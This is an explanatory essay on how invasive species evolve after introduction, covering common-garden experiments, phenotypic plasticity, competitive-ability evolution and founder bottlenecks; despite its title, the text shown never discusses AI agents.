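# Rapid Evolution of Invasive Species After Introduction, and What It Suggests About Replicating AI Agents

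## Evolution within decades of an introduction: the terms and the evidence needed

An invasive species is one that people have carried outside the region where it evolved, and that then establishes itself, spreads and causes harm. Biologists call the region of origin the native range and the new region the introduced range. Many invasive species change genetically after the move. *Biological invasions, climate change and genomics* lists copepods (small crustaceans) that adapted to water of different salinity, soapberry bugs that adapted to new host plants, and rabbits that diverged along a heat gradient in Australia. Contemporary evolution is heritable change that happens fast enough for people to observe, over years to centuries.

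The South African beach daisy, *Arctotheca populifolia*, which reached Australia in the 1930s, is an unusually clear case. *Weedy and seedy* (Brandenburger, Maslen and colleagues, 2022) compared Australian plants with plants from Arniston, the South African population that genetic markers had pointed to as the source. Both were raised in a Sydney glasshouse with the same soil, water and temperature. Almost all of the Australian plants (99%) flowered, compared with 43% of the South African ones. They averaged 13 flower heads each, compared with 1.2, and set more than ten times as many seeds. However, only 74% survived the eleven-month experiment, compared with 87% of the South African plants. The daisy had changed this much in under 90 years, but natural selection is only one of several processes that could have changed it.

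### Stages, genes and the conditions for selection

An invasion begins with introduction, when people release individuals in a new region, deliberately or by accident. Establishment follows if those individuals breed well enough to sustain the population without new arrivals. During spread, their descendants colonise places further and further from the point of release, as cane toads have in Australia. Many introductions never reach this stage. *Introduction to the special issue*, which opens a collection of papers on tree invasions, predicts that rapid evolution will matter most during establishment and spread, when the newcomers are most likely to meet new pressures.

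A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops or functions, and most genes come in several variants. An organism's genotype is the set of variants it carries. A trait is any measurable feature, such as height, flowering date or resistance to a poison. Mutation, a change in the DNA, creates new variants, but useful ones arise rarely. Fast evolution therefore often relies on standing variation, the variants already present in the population before selection begins to favour them.

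Two processes then make variants more or less common. Under selection, a variant spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. Under genetic drift, a variant spreads or disappears by chance, and this effect is strongest in small populations. If only two plants carry a variant and a landslide buries both, the variant is lost even if it was useful.

Evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Individuals must differ in a trait, parents must pass part of that difference to their offspring, and individuals with some versions of the trait must leave more offspring than others. A field of genetically identical plants can lose half its plants to drought without evolving, because the survivors carry the same genes as the plants that died.

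Geneticists put the three conditions into one formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the average of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of trait variation due to genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If plants average 50 cm, the parents average 54 cm and heritability is 0.25, then S is 4 cm, R is 1 cm, and the next generation averages 51 cm. Ten such generations, which take an annual weed ten years, would add 10 cm, or 20%, if selection and heritability held steady (they seldom do).

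### Four explanations for one difference

Merilä and Hendry (2014), in *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity*, separate three claims that studies of changing populations tend to conflate: that a change is genetic, that it is adaptive (it improves survival or reproduction where the organism lives), and that a particular cause produced it. They wrote about climate change, but these claims also need to be separated when an introduced population differs from its source, because there are four competing explanations for the difference.

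The environment alone may account for the difference. Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. *Phenological Variation in Ambrosia artemisiifolia L. Facilitates Near Future Establishment* reports an experiment on common ragweed, a North American plant now widespread in Europe. The plants took longer to flower in a garden in Uppsala, Sweden, than in one in Osijek, Croatia. Both gardens held plants from the same populations, so evolution did not cause the delay.

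The chance makeup of a founding group can produce a fully genetic difference without any selection. *Genetic depletion does not prevent rapid evolution in island‐introduced lizards* describes how researchers moved ten adult wall lizards to the tiny Croatian islet of Pod Mrčaru in 1971. Ten animals are a small sample, and if they had happened to carry genes for longer legs than the lizards left behind, the islet's population would have started out long-legged.

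An introduced population may also descend from a mix of several native populations. Bossdorf, Auge and colleagues (2005), in *Phenotypic and genetic differentiation between native and introduced plant populations*, reviewed the molecular studies available at the time and concluded that invasive plants have usually been introduced more than once. When descendants of separate native populations interbreed, a process called admixture, their offspring can differ from every native population.

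The remaining explanation is selection after arrival, in which variants that suit the new conditions become more common over generations. It can work alongside the others. For example, admixture supplies variation for selection to act on.

### What each kind of evidence can exclude

Measurements in the wild do not rule out any of the four. Bossdorf and colleagues found that plants were larger or more fertile in the introduced range in seven of nine field comparisons, but richer soil or fewer insects would produce the same result.

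Researchers therefore use common-garden experiments, in which they raise offspring from native and introduced populations in the same conditions. A difference that persists there is probably inherited. Bossdorf and colleagues counted 45 independent studies of this general kind, covering 24 plant species, and the introduced plants grew more in 20 of 36 tests of growth. The design cannot distinguish selection from founder effects or admixture. *Differences in Competitive Ability between Plants from Nonnative and Native Populations*, on a tropical weed, acknowledges that it cannot rule out founder effects and that almost no other study of invasive evolution can either. *Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species* (Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey, 2013) pooled such experiments and found that introduced plants had changed in growth and defence, but in no general direction. Different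 selection in different places could explain that result, as could chance.

Maternal effects can also mislead a common garden experiment. A mother plant on rich soil puts more nutrients into her seeds, and her offspring grow large whatever genes they carry. To avoid this, researchers can raise one generation in shared conditions and experiment on its offspring, as Brandenburger and colleagues did with their daisies. Few studies include this step. Bossdorf and colleagues found one that did, and *Strong patterns of intraspecific variation and local adaptation in Great Basin plants* counted 19 among 327 experiments on plants of the American West.

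How much this weakens the evidence is debatable. Maternal effects mostly influence early life, according to *Evidence of local adaptation to aridity but not nitrogen deposition* (2025), which cites a knapweed experiment in which they disappeared after eight weeks. In plants grown from wild-collected seed, seedling size is therefore weak evidence of genetic change, and seed output at maturity is somewhat better.

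The choice of native plants matters too, because many species vary gradually with latitude in their native range. A difference between southern native plants and northern introduced ones may therefore reflect only geography. Brandenburger and colleagues cite a review of 32 comparisons in which accounting for such gradients could change the size of a difference, or even reverse it. Comparing the introduced plants with their actual source avoids the problem, but researchers can rarely identify that source.

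A common-garden experiment with only one set of conditions can miss a genetic difference between populations. In *Evidence of Adaptive Evolutionary Divergence during Biological Invasion*, Lucek, Sivasundar and Seehausen (2012) bred sticklebacks from a lake and a stream in a part of Switzerland that the fish had recently invaded. The lake fish grew faster than the stream fish on lake-like food, but the two grew alike on stream-like food, so an experiment using only the stream-like diet would have missed the genetic difference.

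In a reciprocal transplant, researchers grow each population at its own site and at the other's. *A Meta-Analysis of Local Adaptation in Plants* (Leimu and Fischer 2008) found that local plants outperformed outsiders at 71% of sites in the experiments it compiled. Drift and founder effects don't systematically match plants to places, so local plants doing better at both sites is good evidence of selection. It doesn't show when the selection happened, because the lineage may already have been adapted to a similar climate in its native range. The method is also harder to use with invaders. Brandenburger and colleagues judged it ethically questionable to plant imported seed in natural ecosystems, even where the law allows it.

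Researchers estimate heritability by comparing relatives of known degree, such as siblings and half-siblings. The estimate helps show whether a trait meets the inheritance condition and so could respond to selection. It cannot explain differences between populations, though people often misread it that way. If seed from one mixed bag is sown on a rich plot and a poor plot, height may be highly heritable within each plot even though soil causes the entire difference in average height between them.

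High heritability does not guarantee a strong response outdoors. *Rapid adaptation and extinction across climates in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments* (2025) reports a heritability of 0.93 for flowering time in thale cress, a small plant widely used in genetics, when it is grown in growth chambers. Yet at a cold site in Estonia, the correlation between a strain's flowering time and its change in frequency was only 0.07.

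Dated samples show when a change happened. Measurements of herbarium sheets and museum skins can show that leaves shrank or wings lengthened over a century, but they can't rule out plasticity, because a plant's form also depends on the summer it grew in. DNA from the same specimens gives the frequency of each variant at each date. This establishes genetic change but not its cause, and the frequencies may be biased because collectors did not choose specimens at random.

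Stored seed that still germinates is better evidence, because researchers can grow past and present plants side by side in what they call a resurrection experiment. *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* (Sultan, Horgan-Kobelski and colleagues, 2012) examined *Polygonum cespitosum*, an Asian annual that had recently begun to move from shade into open ground in the north-eastern United States. The study compared seed lines from 1994 and 2005, eleven generations apart, from three populations, after growing them for one generation in a shared glasshouse. In sunny, moderately moist conditions, the 2005 plants made about 25% more seed by weight in one population and 30–35% more in another. In the third, they made no more seed by weight, but their seeds were smaller and more numerous.

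Tests of seedling growth found no harm from seed age. Gene flow is an unlikely cause because the seeds drop to the ground and the populations remained genetically distinct. The populations were also founded long ago, so selection is the best explanation for the gain in sun. The change was not extremely fast, with most rates across the three populations between 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations per generation, or about half to nearly one standard deviation over the whole interval.

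Genome scans look for signs of selection by reading the DNA of many individuals at thousands of positions or more. Researchers search for stretches where two populations differ far more than elsewhere, or where diversity has dropped sharply around one variant. Such stretches suggest selection because founding, drift and admixture affect the whole genome, whereas selection acts at particular places.

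Genome scans for selection can produce both false positives and false negatives. A bottleneck, a sharp fall in population size, can make genetic variation so uneven across the genome that regions not under selection stand out. Selection on standing variation can leave a "soft sweep", in which several versions of a gene rise in frequency together. Kołodziejczyk, Fijarczyk and colleagues (2025) warn in *Genomic investigations of successful invasions* that this pattern may look like no selection. Many of the 120 genomic papers they reviewed reported genes under selection, but few followed populations through time or measured survival and reproduction.

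Foresters in southern Brazil planted trials of loblolly pine in 1973 and 1975, using the same seed sources in the same numbers at every site, and the trees have since spread outwards. *Rapid increase in growth and productivity can aid invasions* reports 25 genes that shifted in frequency during the spread. Because the sites were planted alike, unequal founding cannot be the cause. Drift during the spread still could be, and most of the shifts occurred in one population and not the others, as drift would predict. However, many of the genes have important functions, such as moving sugar or taking up nitrate, which may point to selection.

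The evidence for the beach daisy largely meets these standards. The shared glasshouse controls for plasticity, the extra generation for maternal effects, and the known source for admixture. The remaining question is whether selection or founding luck caused the change. Brandenburger and colleagues argue that a tenfold gain in seed must be adaptive, and they are probably right, since random loss of variants usually harms a plant. But a glasshouse with drip watering and hand pollination resembles neither coast, and the Australian plants retain at most 3% of the native genetic diversity, so chance could have had a large effect. The close agreement among four Australian populations is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four descend from the same introduction.

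### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, introduced plants of a roadside weed average 120 cm in the field and plants from the presumed source average 100 cm, a difference of 20%. In a common garden, the averages are 112 cm and 100 cm, a difference of 12%.

The garden is a third environment, and the gap might be 5% or 18% in a drier one, so the 20 points cannot be divided into 12 genetic and 8 plastic. The estimate also has sampling error. If the 12% has a standard error of 5 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 22%. Because the interval excludes zero, the populations differ in something their seeds carry, but it includes 20%, so the experiment has not shown that plasticity contributed anything.

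If the seeds came straight from the roadside, part of the 12% gap may come from how the mothers provisioned them. If the gap shrinks to 5% after one generation in shared conditions, the best estimate is that maternal effects accounted for 7 of the 12 points. If the full 12% persists, it is reasonable to conclude that the difference is inherited, but that doesn't prove selection caused it.

Whether chance at founding could explain a 12% height difference depends on the number of founders and the inherited variation in the source population, which the garden experiment does not provide. Suppose inherited height in the source population has a standard deviation of 15% of the average. The average of five random founders then has a standard deviation of 15/√5, or 6.7%, and will differ from the source average by 12% or more, in either direction, about one time in fourteen. Drift in the first small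 generations raises those odds. With fifty founders, the standard deviation falls to 2.1%, and chance at founding is no longer a plausible explanation. Admixture can produce the same difference without chance. If half the weed's ancestry came from another native region, where plants are genetically 24% taller, the expected difference is 12%.

The case for selection would be stronger if the weed came from dozens of founders from one known source, and if taller plants were shown to leave more seed along the roads where it now grows. The strongest evidence would be seed from the first years of the invasion that grew into shorter plants than today's seed does in the same garden.

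## Phenotypic plasticity versus genetic change in successful invaders

The height gap in the roadside-weed example could change from one garden to another because genotypes respond differently to the same conditions. A reaction norm describes the response of one genotype: it is a graph of the genotype's trait value against the environment. In the simplest case it is a straight line:

trait = a + b × E

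E measures the environment, such as water supply, a is the trait value where E is zero, and the slope b is the plasticity. A flat line means the genotype grows the same everywhere.

Suppose plants from the native source average 40 cm in a dry garden and 60 cm in a wet one. If introduced plants also average 40 and 60 cm, the species was already plastic before anyone moved it. If they average 40 and 75 cm, they have evolved greater plasticity. If they average 50 and 70 cm, they have evolved to be taller everywhere and are as plastic as before. An experimenter who used only a wet garden could not distinguish the last two cases, because the introduced plants would be taller in both.

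A steeper slope does not always benefit the plant. Poor soil stunts most plants, for example, and this plasticity does them no good. To show that plasticity helped an invader, researchers have to show that it raised the invader's survival or reproduction.

### One genotype for many places

In 1965 the botanist Herbert Baker suggested that some weeds succeed because they carry a "general-purpose genotype" that lets them grow and reproduce in a wide range of conditions without adapting to each. Invaders that reproduce clonally are a good test of the idea because they have little genetic variation for selection to act on.

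Fountain grass, which is native to Africa and the Middle East, sets seed without fertilisation, so its seedlings are copies of the mother. *Super-Genotype* (Le Roux, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2007) compared plants from Egypt, where the grass is native, with plants from Namibia, South Africa, California and Hawaii. All 320 plants were identical at 19 fast-mutating stretches of DNA. The researchers then grew seedlings from Hawaii and South Africa at different levels of water and nutrients, and added Egyptian seedlings in a test of nitrogen supply. Growth changed with the conditions, but the reaction norms, which plot growth against conditions, had statistically indistinguishable slopes and heights across regions. Differences between regions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in growth.

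This is good evidence that fountain grass was plastic before it left its native range, though only one test included the Egyptian plants and the experiments ended before flowering. It is weaker evidence that plasticity made the grass invasive, because there was no genotype with less plasticity to compare it with. The same genotype forms dense stands in Hawaii but stays on roadsides in Namibia, so something other than its genes must determine where it invades.

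Other clones have spread almost as widely. *The winner takes it all* reports that one form of *Kalanchoe × houghtonii*, a hybrid succulent, has a single genotype in the Mediterranean, Australia and America. An invader could also spread widely if it arrived as many clones, each suited to a different habitat, but then the clones should live in different places. Andersen, Jordal and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Improbable but true*, using an ambrosia beetle that mates with its siblings and has recently colonised Costa Rica. Its two long-separated genetic lineages lived in the same places and did not differ in ecology, which fits Baker's idea better.

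The idea applies to fewer species than it first seems to, because many supposedly clonal plants have occasional sex and high genetic diversity (*Geographical Parthenogenesis in Alpine and Arctic Plants*). Clonal species are over-represented more than fourfold among invertebrate pests, according to *Unravelling the Paradox of Loss of Genetic Variation during Invasion*, but plasticity need not be the reason. A clone can also found a population from one individual and puts no resources into males.

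### Are invaders more plastic than other species?

If plasticity makes a good invader, invasive species should be more plastic than others, but reviews disagree about whether they are. *A Test for Pre-Adapted Phenotypic Plasticity in the Invasive Tree Acer negundo* reports that Davidson and colleagues pooled 75 pairs of invasive and native species and found that the invaders were more plastic regardless of the trait. According to *How ecological and evolutionary theory expanded the ‘ideal weed’ concept*, Palacio-López and Gianoli found no average difference in plasticity between invasive and non-invasive species.

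Much of the disagreement probably comes from which species the invaders are compared with. Comparing them with natives does not isolate what makes a species invasive, because a native species may be invasive on another continent. Comparing them with introduced species that failed to spread comes closer. *Trait Values, Not Trait Plasticity, Best Explain Invasive Species' Performance* compared ten species of pine, some invasive and some not. The two groups differed in the average value of nearly every trait, but plasticity did not differ significantly in any trait. Most traits tended towards greater plasticity in the invaders, and ten species give little statistical power, though they were enough to show the differences in averages.

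*The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* cites a recent meta-analysis in which invaders were more plastic than related natives, but their plasticity was not associated with greater fitness. The analysis did not separate plasticity that the species brought with them from plasticity that evolved later. That distinction is hard to make by comparing different species and requires comparisons within a species. *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments* lists five such comparisons, with mixed results. One invasive plant was more plastic than plants from its ancestral range, and another was equally plastic in 20 traits. A third had become more plastic in some traits and less in others, a fourth was more plastic than its ancestors grown from old seed, and an invasive fish was less plastic than its relatives in the native range.

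### Japanese knotweed in two gardens

The most informative of these within-species comparisons include the source of the invasion. Japanese knotweed (*Reynoutria japonica*) reached Europe in the mid-19th century and North America before 1873. The introduced populations have almost no genetic diversity and probably descend from one female plant. *General‐purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) covers 128 populations: 50 from China, 46 from Europe, 27 from North America and five from around Nagasaki in Japan, the likely source. The Japanese and introduced plants shared one type of chloroplast DNA, while the Chinese plants had 26 other types.

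The researchers first grew all the plants in one glasshouse for a season. They then cut pieces of rhizome (underground stem) to similar size and planted them in two gardens in China. One was in tropical Xishuangbanna, near the southern limit of the native range, and the other was in cooler Shanghai, near its centre. They measured 983 plants across the two gardens. Among other traits, they counted each plant's ramets, the separate shoots it sends up from its rhizome, as a measure of clonal growth.

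| Share of trait variation explained | Height | Stem diameter | Number of ramets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: China against the other three regions | 38.55% | 14.94% | 47.72% |
| Average: Japan against Europe and North America | 0.01% | 0.43% | 0.12% |
| Response to garden: China against the other three | 0.15% | 3.48% | 6.95% |
| Response to garden: Japan against Europe and North America | 0.09% | 0.29% | 0.67% |

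Introduced knotweed was shorter and far more clonal than native plants from China, but native plants from Japan already had those traits. If Wang and colleagues had sampled only Chinese plants from the native range, they would have concluded that the traits evolved after introduction. All four groups produced nearly the same aboveground biomass, even though an earlier survey had found that introduced plants were larger in the field. The size difference in the field therefore came mostly from the environment.

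The introduced plants differed from the Japanese ones in two of the seven reaction norms. Their ramet numbers changed more between gardens, and their stem diameter changed less. Wang and colleagues conclude that plasticity in clonal growth evolved after introduction and may have helped the invasion. The difference in slope is statistically significant (P < 0.001) but small, and evolution is not the only explanation. If one plant founded most of the introduced populations, those populations inherited its reaction norm, which may have been steeper than the average of the 34 plants from five Japanese populations. Wang and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they could not verify exactly where in Japan the introduced plants came from. Neither garden had the climate of Europe or North America. There is much stronger evidence that knotweed's clonal habit came from Japan than that its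 plasticity evolved abroad.

### Evolution of increased competitive ability

Invaders may also evolve different traits that hold in every environment. Blossey and Nötzold proposed the best-known version of this claim in 1995, using purple loosestrife as their example. They called it the evolution of increased competitive ability, usually shortened to EICA. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the native range, specialist insects attack the plant, so selection favours costly defences such as toxins or tough leaves.
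2. A plant has limited resources, and what it spends on defence it cannot spend on growth.
3. People move the plant without its specialist insects.
4. Genotypes that spend less on defence then grow faster, crowd out their neighbours and leave more offspring.

Introduced plants should therefore be larger, more competitive and less well defended than native ones in the same garden.

*Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species* describes direct evidence that defences decline when insects disappear. When researchers kept insects off evening primrose with insecticide, plants with high levels of defensive chemicals became rarer within a few generations. The premise that introduced plants escape their enemies is weaker, because generalist insects, which eat many kinds of plants, live almost everywhere, and governments often import specialists to control weeds. The shifting defence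 hypothesis revises the argument to account for these insects. It predicts that introduced plants lose the defences that work against specialists, such as tannins and tough leaves, and gain toxins that work against generalists.

Burr clover, a Mediterranean plant that reached the Americas nearly 500 years ago, has evolved different defences there, so the prediction that invaders simply lose their defences is too crude. An earlier experiment had found that a generalist caterpillar preferred plants from the native range, which meant the American plants had become less palatable. Rowe, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of Rapid Evolution in Herbivory Defense Responses With Conserved Trade‐Offs*, then tested a generalist and a more specialised caterpillar. The caterpillars' preferences between undamaged leaves and leaves that had already responded to damage differed between native and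 American plants. The trade-off between the two kinds of defence remained, since plants with stronger standing defences mounted weaker responses to attack in both ranges.

Reviews of EICA also disagree. The 2013 meta-analysis covered 27 studies and found that introduced plants grew larger than native ones when they had no competitors. They did not reproduce more, compete better or defend themselves less. The competition result came from 18 measurements in five studies, all of how well the invader withstood its neighbours. The analysis excluded measurements of how strongly the invader suppressed those neighbours.

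Callaway, Lucero and colleagues (2022), in *The EICA is dead?*, analysed 93 studies and separated structural from chemical defences. Introduced plants suppressed their neighbours more than native plants did, and they had weaker structural defences. The earlier analysis had pooled eight measures of leaf structure with 39 of leaf chemistry, which could have hidden a change in structure. But the newer result depends mainly on leaf mass per unit area, and fast-growing plants tend to have light leaves anyway, so some of the apparent loss of defence may reflect faster growth. Callaway and colleagues also warn that selection could change growth and defence separately, without any trade-off between them.

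### Horseweed on three continents

An unusually large test appeared in September 2026. Nagy, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid and repeated evolution of increased competitive ability in a global invader*, studied Canadian horseweed, *Erigeron canadensis*, a North American annual that has lived in Europe since the 17th century. They compared 100 native populations with 165 from Eurasia and Africa in a glasshouse in Montana. Each plant grew alone, with four others from its own population, or with one plant each of ribwort plantain, cheatgrass, prickly lettuce and white clover. After six weeks, the researchers cut the water to a quarter in half of the pots, and 12 weeks later they harvested the plants. They calculated competitive ability as

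λ / √(α<sub>ii</sub> × α<sub>ij</sub>)

where λ is the plant's growth rate alone, α<sub>ii</sub> is the growth it loses per neighbour of its own species, and α<sub>ij</sub> is the loss per neighbour of another species. If two populations grow equally well alone but neighbours of both kinds cost one of them 20% less, its score is 25% higher.

Introduced plants scored 19.2% higher than native ones. Drought lowered the scores of both groups, by 12.9% overall, but the introduced plants still scored higher. This difference could arise without evolution if people happened to transport one strong lineage, so Nagy and colleagues read 4,601 positions in the plants' DNA and sorted the populations into four genetic clusters. In one cluster, Mediterranean plants scored 37.1% higher than their relatives from western North America. In another, plants from eastern Asia scored 34.2% higher than those from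 eastern North America. A third cluster, near the northern edge of the species' distribution, showed no significant difference. The fourth was dominant only in introduced populations, so they could not compare it across ranges.

Repeated evolution is therefore the best explanation, though the evidence comes from only two clusters. For chance to explain the result, it would have had to favour strong competitors when populations were founded in both the Mediterranean and eastern Asia. Maternal effects may also have influenced the result, because the seed came straight from the field and from only one plant per population. The researchers chose seedlings of similar size to limit these effects.

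The gains appeared only in competition with other species, where introduced plants tolerated their neighbours 28.4% better and suppressed them 38.0% more. Nagy and colleagues infer that new neighbours drove the change, since horseweed competes with its own kind in both ranges. But plants in each own-species pot came from the same population, which weakens this evidence. A population that had become better at suppressing others also faced stronger neighbours, so the two gains could cancel out. All four rival species are native to Eurasia, so the experiment does not show whether introduced horseweed would do as well against plants native to North America.

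The horseweed results support Blossey and Nötzold's prediction but not their explanation. Earlier experiments that Nagy and colleagues cite found that introduced horseweed was larger, but its defences against herbivores were no weaker and it was no more vulnerable to soil fungi. The results also show how the 2013 meta-analysis could have missed a real gain in competitive ability, since it excluded suppression, where horseweed gained most, and combined competition within and between species. But knotweed grew no more than its native relatives, so only some invaders seem to evolve increased competitive ability.

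### How plasticity delays or precedes genetic change

Plasticity can slow evolution by bringing a population's traits closer to those its new site favours, which weakens selection. Suppose a site favours plants 60 cm tall, the newcomers average 40 cm at home, and the selection differential is a tenth of the gap between their height and 60 cm. With a heritability of 0.25, newcomers that stay at 40 cm evolve by 0.5 cm per generation. If the new conditions make them grow to 55 cm without genetic change, the gap is 5 cm and they evolve by about 0.13 cm per generation. They evolve a quarter as fast, but they are more likely to survive long enough to adapt. *Traits correlate with invasive success more than plasticity* describes plasticity in colonising populations as a temporary buffer of this kind.

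Le Roux and colleagues argue that fountain grass is an extreme case, in which plasticity removed the need for local adaptation. That may be right, but a single clone could hardly have adapted quickly even if it had needed to.

Plasticity can also come before genetic change and expose variation that selection can act on. Two genotypes may grow to the same height in the native range but to different heights in a new climate, because their reaction norms differ. Biologists call such hidden differences cryptic genetic variation. Once the new environment exposes them, heritability rises and selection can favour the genotypes with the better response. The resulting change in the reaction norm is called genetic accommodation. If heritability in the example doubled to 0.5, the plastic population would evolve twice as fast, by 0.25 cm per generation.

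Jerusalem artichoke may have followed this route. Wang and colleagues cite work by Bock and colleagues in which introduced plants were better able to make extra clonal offspring when well watered, an ability associated with two regions of the genome. Crossing between lineages had also given the introduced plants extra vigour, so accommodation was not the only process involved. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar history for knotweed, but a population descended from one plant has few genetic differences between individuals to expose. New mutations in the cells that form shoots could supply some.

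*The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* proposes that a population founded by a few individuals might become more plastic as a result. The bottleneck can remove variation in genes that have the same effect in every environment, and selection would then have to work through genes whose effects depend on the environment. This could help explain why many introduced species stay rare for years before they spread. The hypothesis predicts that introduced populations will have steeper reaction norms than native ones and less variation in the genes with constant effects.

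## The genetic paradox of invasion: adapting from a few founders

An invader that is plastic enough can spread without evolving, as fountain grass seems to have done. Invaders that do evolve are harder to explain, because many of them descend from very few individuals. Biologists call this the genetic paradox of invasion. It has the form of an argument:

1. A few founders carry little of the genetic variation in their native range.
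2. A population with little variation has little capacity to adapt.
3. Invaders that descend from a few founders adapt to their new range anyway.

If the first two statements are true, the third should rarely be. *Surviving the Squeeze* (Bode, Mason and colleagues, 2026) separates adaptation from persistence. It is also puzzling that small populations persist and grow, because relatives in them mate with each other and their offspring tend to survive and reproduce less well.

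### What one bottleneck removes

Expected heterozygosity, H, is the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from a population are different variants. Most animals and many plants are diploid, which means that each individual carries two copies of every gene. If N diploid founders start a new population, then on average

H<sub>new</sub> = H<sub>old</sub> × (1 − 1/(2N))

N founders hold 2N copies of each gene. Two copies drawn from the next generation descend from the same founder copy with probability 1/(2N), in which case they are identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two copies from the old population do. A population started by ten founders therefore has 1/20, or 5%, less heterozygosity than the old one. Australia's cane toads descend from 101 animals brought from Hawai'i in 1935, so they should have lost only 1/202, or 0.5%, in the move.

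The number of variants falls much faster. A variant with frequency p fails to make the journey if all 2N founder copies are of some other kind, which happens with probability

(1 − p)<sup>2N</sup>

| Frequency of the variant in the source | Chance that 10 founders miss it | Chance that 101 founders miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |

Rare variants are lost first because a small sample is unlikely to include any of their few copies. They also contribute little to heterozygosity. Two random copies of a gene with a 1% variant differ only 2% of the time, compared with 50% for a gene with two equally common variants. A population can therefore lose most of its rare variants and keep nearly all of its heterozygosity.

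Both formulas assume that the founders are a random sample and breed equally. They also cover only one generation, and a population loses more variation in each further generation that it stays small. A population that stays at ten for ten generations loses 40% of its heterozygosity, while one that starts at ten and doubles every generation loses about 10% in total, however long the doubling continues.

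The wall lizards of Cincinnati, Ohio, descend from about ten founders that someone collected near Lake Garda in Italy and released around 1951. They now live throughout the metropolitan area. Bode and colleagues sequenced nine lizards from northern Italy, ten caught in Cincinnati in 2007 and ten caught there in 2022. Heterozygosity was 0.35 in the Italian sample, 0.32 in the 2007 sample and 0.36 in the 2022 sample. The 2007 figure is 9% below the Italian one, close to the loss expected in a population that doubles every generation, but the standard errors are about 0.02, so the data also fit no loss.

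The true loss was probably larger, because Bode and colleagues discarded variants with a frequency below 5% before making these comparisons, and a bottleneck removes rare variants first. Another measure, the average share of DNA positions at which two copies differ, fell by roughly a third, from 0.008 in Italy to 0.005 in Cincinnati in 2007, although they describe it as strikingly similar across populations.

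Cane toads lost far more than 0.5% of their heterozygosity. Cheung, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses*, found a heterozygosity of 0.20–0.22 at most of their sites in French Guiana, part of the native range, and 0.12–0.13 at three sites in northern Australia. That is a loss of about 40%, as much as a population would lose if it stayed at ten individuals for ten generations. The likely reason is that the toads went through several bottlenecks as people moved them from the Guianas to Caribbean islands, then to Hawai'i, and then to Australia. Nobody knows exactly where in the native range they came from, so part of the difference may be due to the choice of native sites.

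### Why traits set by many genes keep most of their variation

For most traits, the loss of variants is only loosely connected to the loss of capacity to adapt, although the paradox also assumes that one means the other. Height, for example, depends on many genes with small effects. If the effects add up, each gene contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the trait's inherited variance, where a is the effect of one copy of the variant. The term 2p(1 − p) is the gene's expected heterozygosity, so a single bottleneck removes the same fraction, 1/(2N), of both the heterozygosity and the variance.

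In the earlier breeder's equation example, ten founders would reduce the heritability from 0.25 to about 0.24 and the response from 1 cm to 0.96 cm per generation. The loss matters more over many generations, because the missing variants would eventually have added to the response.

When many genes affect a trait, selection can also change it in more than one way. If a founding group lacks some of the variants that improve cold tolerance, others can have the same effect. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues call this genetic redundancy and give temperature adaptation as a well-documented case, in which different combinations of genes produce similar results.

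A bottleneck is more likely to prevent adaptation when a trait depends on one rare variant. If 1% of the copies of a gene in the native range protect against a poison, there is an 82% chance that none of ten founders carries a protective copy, and variation in other genes may not make up for the loss. A bottleneck therefore seriously hinders some adaptations and barely affects others, and overall genetic diversity does not reliably predict which.

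### How often invaders lose variation and adapt anyway

The 2025 review by Kołodziejczyk and colleagues is the broadest check on how much genetic variation invaders lose. Of its 101 population studies, 56 reported a bottleneck, but only 19 reported a marked loss of diversity compared with the native range. Another 43 reported a minor loss, no change or an increase, and the other 39 made no comparison. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues conclude that the classical paradox, in which a population adapts despite a real loss of diversity, "seems to be exceptionally rare".

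The review's counts fit "uncommon" better. Of the 60 studies that detected selection in the introduced range, 11 also reported a decrease in diversity, which is nearly one in five. Some of the 11 may be false positives, because bottlenecks can look like selection in genome scans. The review also relied on each paper's description of diversity as high or low, which often wasn't based on a statistical comparison.

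A review of successful invasions also cannot settle whether variation matters, because introductions that failed for lack of it left no population to sequence. The formulas suggest that such failures should be most common where survival depends on one rare variant, but testing this would require evidence from introductions that died out.

Some successful invaders did lose much of their genetic diversity. *Genomic Signatures of Adaptive Evolution in Taenioides sp. During Northward Invasion* reports radical losses of diversity in an invading fish, along with 51 genes that appear to be under selection. *Selection despite low genetic diversity and high gene flow* describes how the descendants of a few bumblebees spread across Tasmania in less than 30 years. According to *A Spectacular Northeast Pacific Invasion by a Low Genetic Diversity Parasite*, the seaweed *Sargassum muticum* has almost no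 genetic variation across most of its worldwide introduced range. But the seaweed may have spread without adapting, in which case it is not an example of the paradox.

### More founders, from more places

The simplest explanation for the paradox is that many invasive populations had more than a few founders. Five separate introductions of ten individuals from one source bring in as many gene copies as a single introduction of fifty. The chance of missing a variant with a frequency of 1% in the source falls from 82% with one introduction of ten to 37% with all five. If the introductions come from different regions, a variant that is rare in one source may be common in another.

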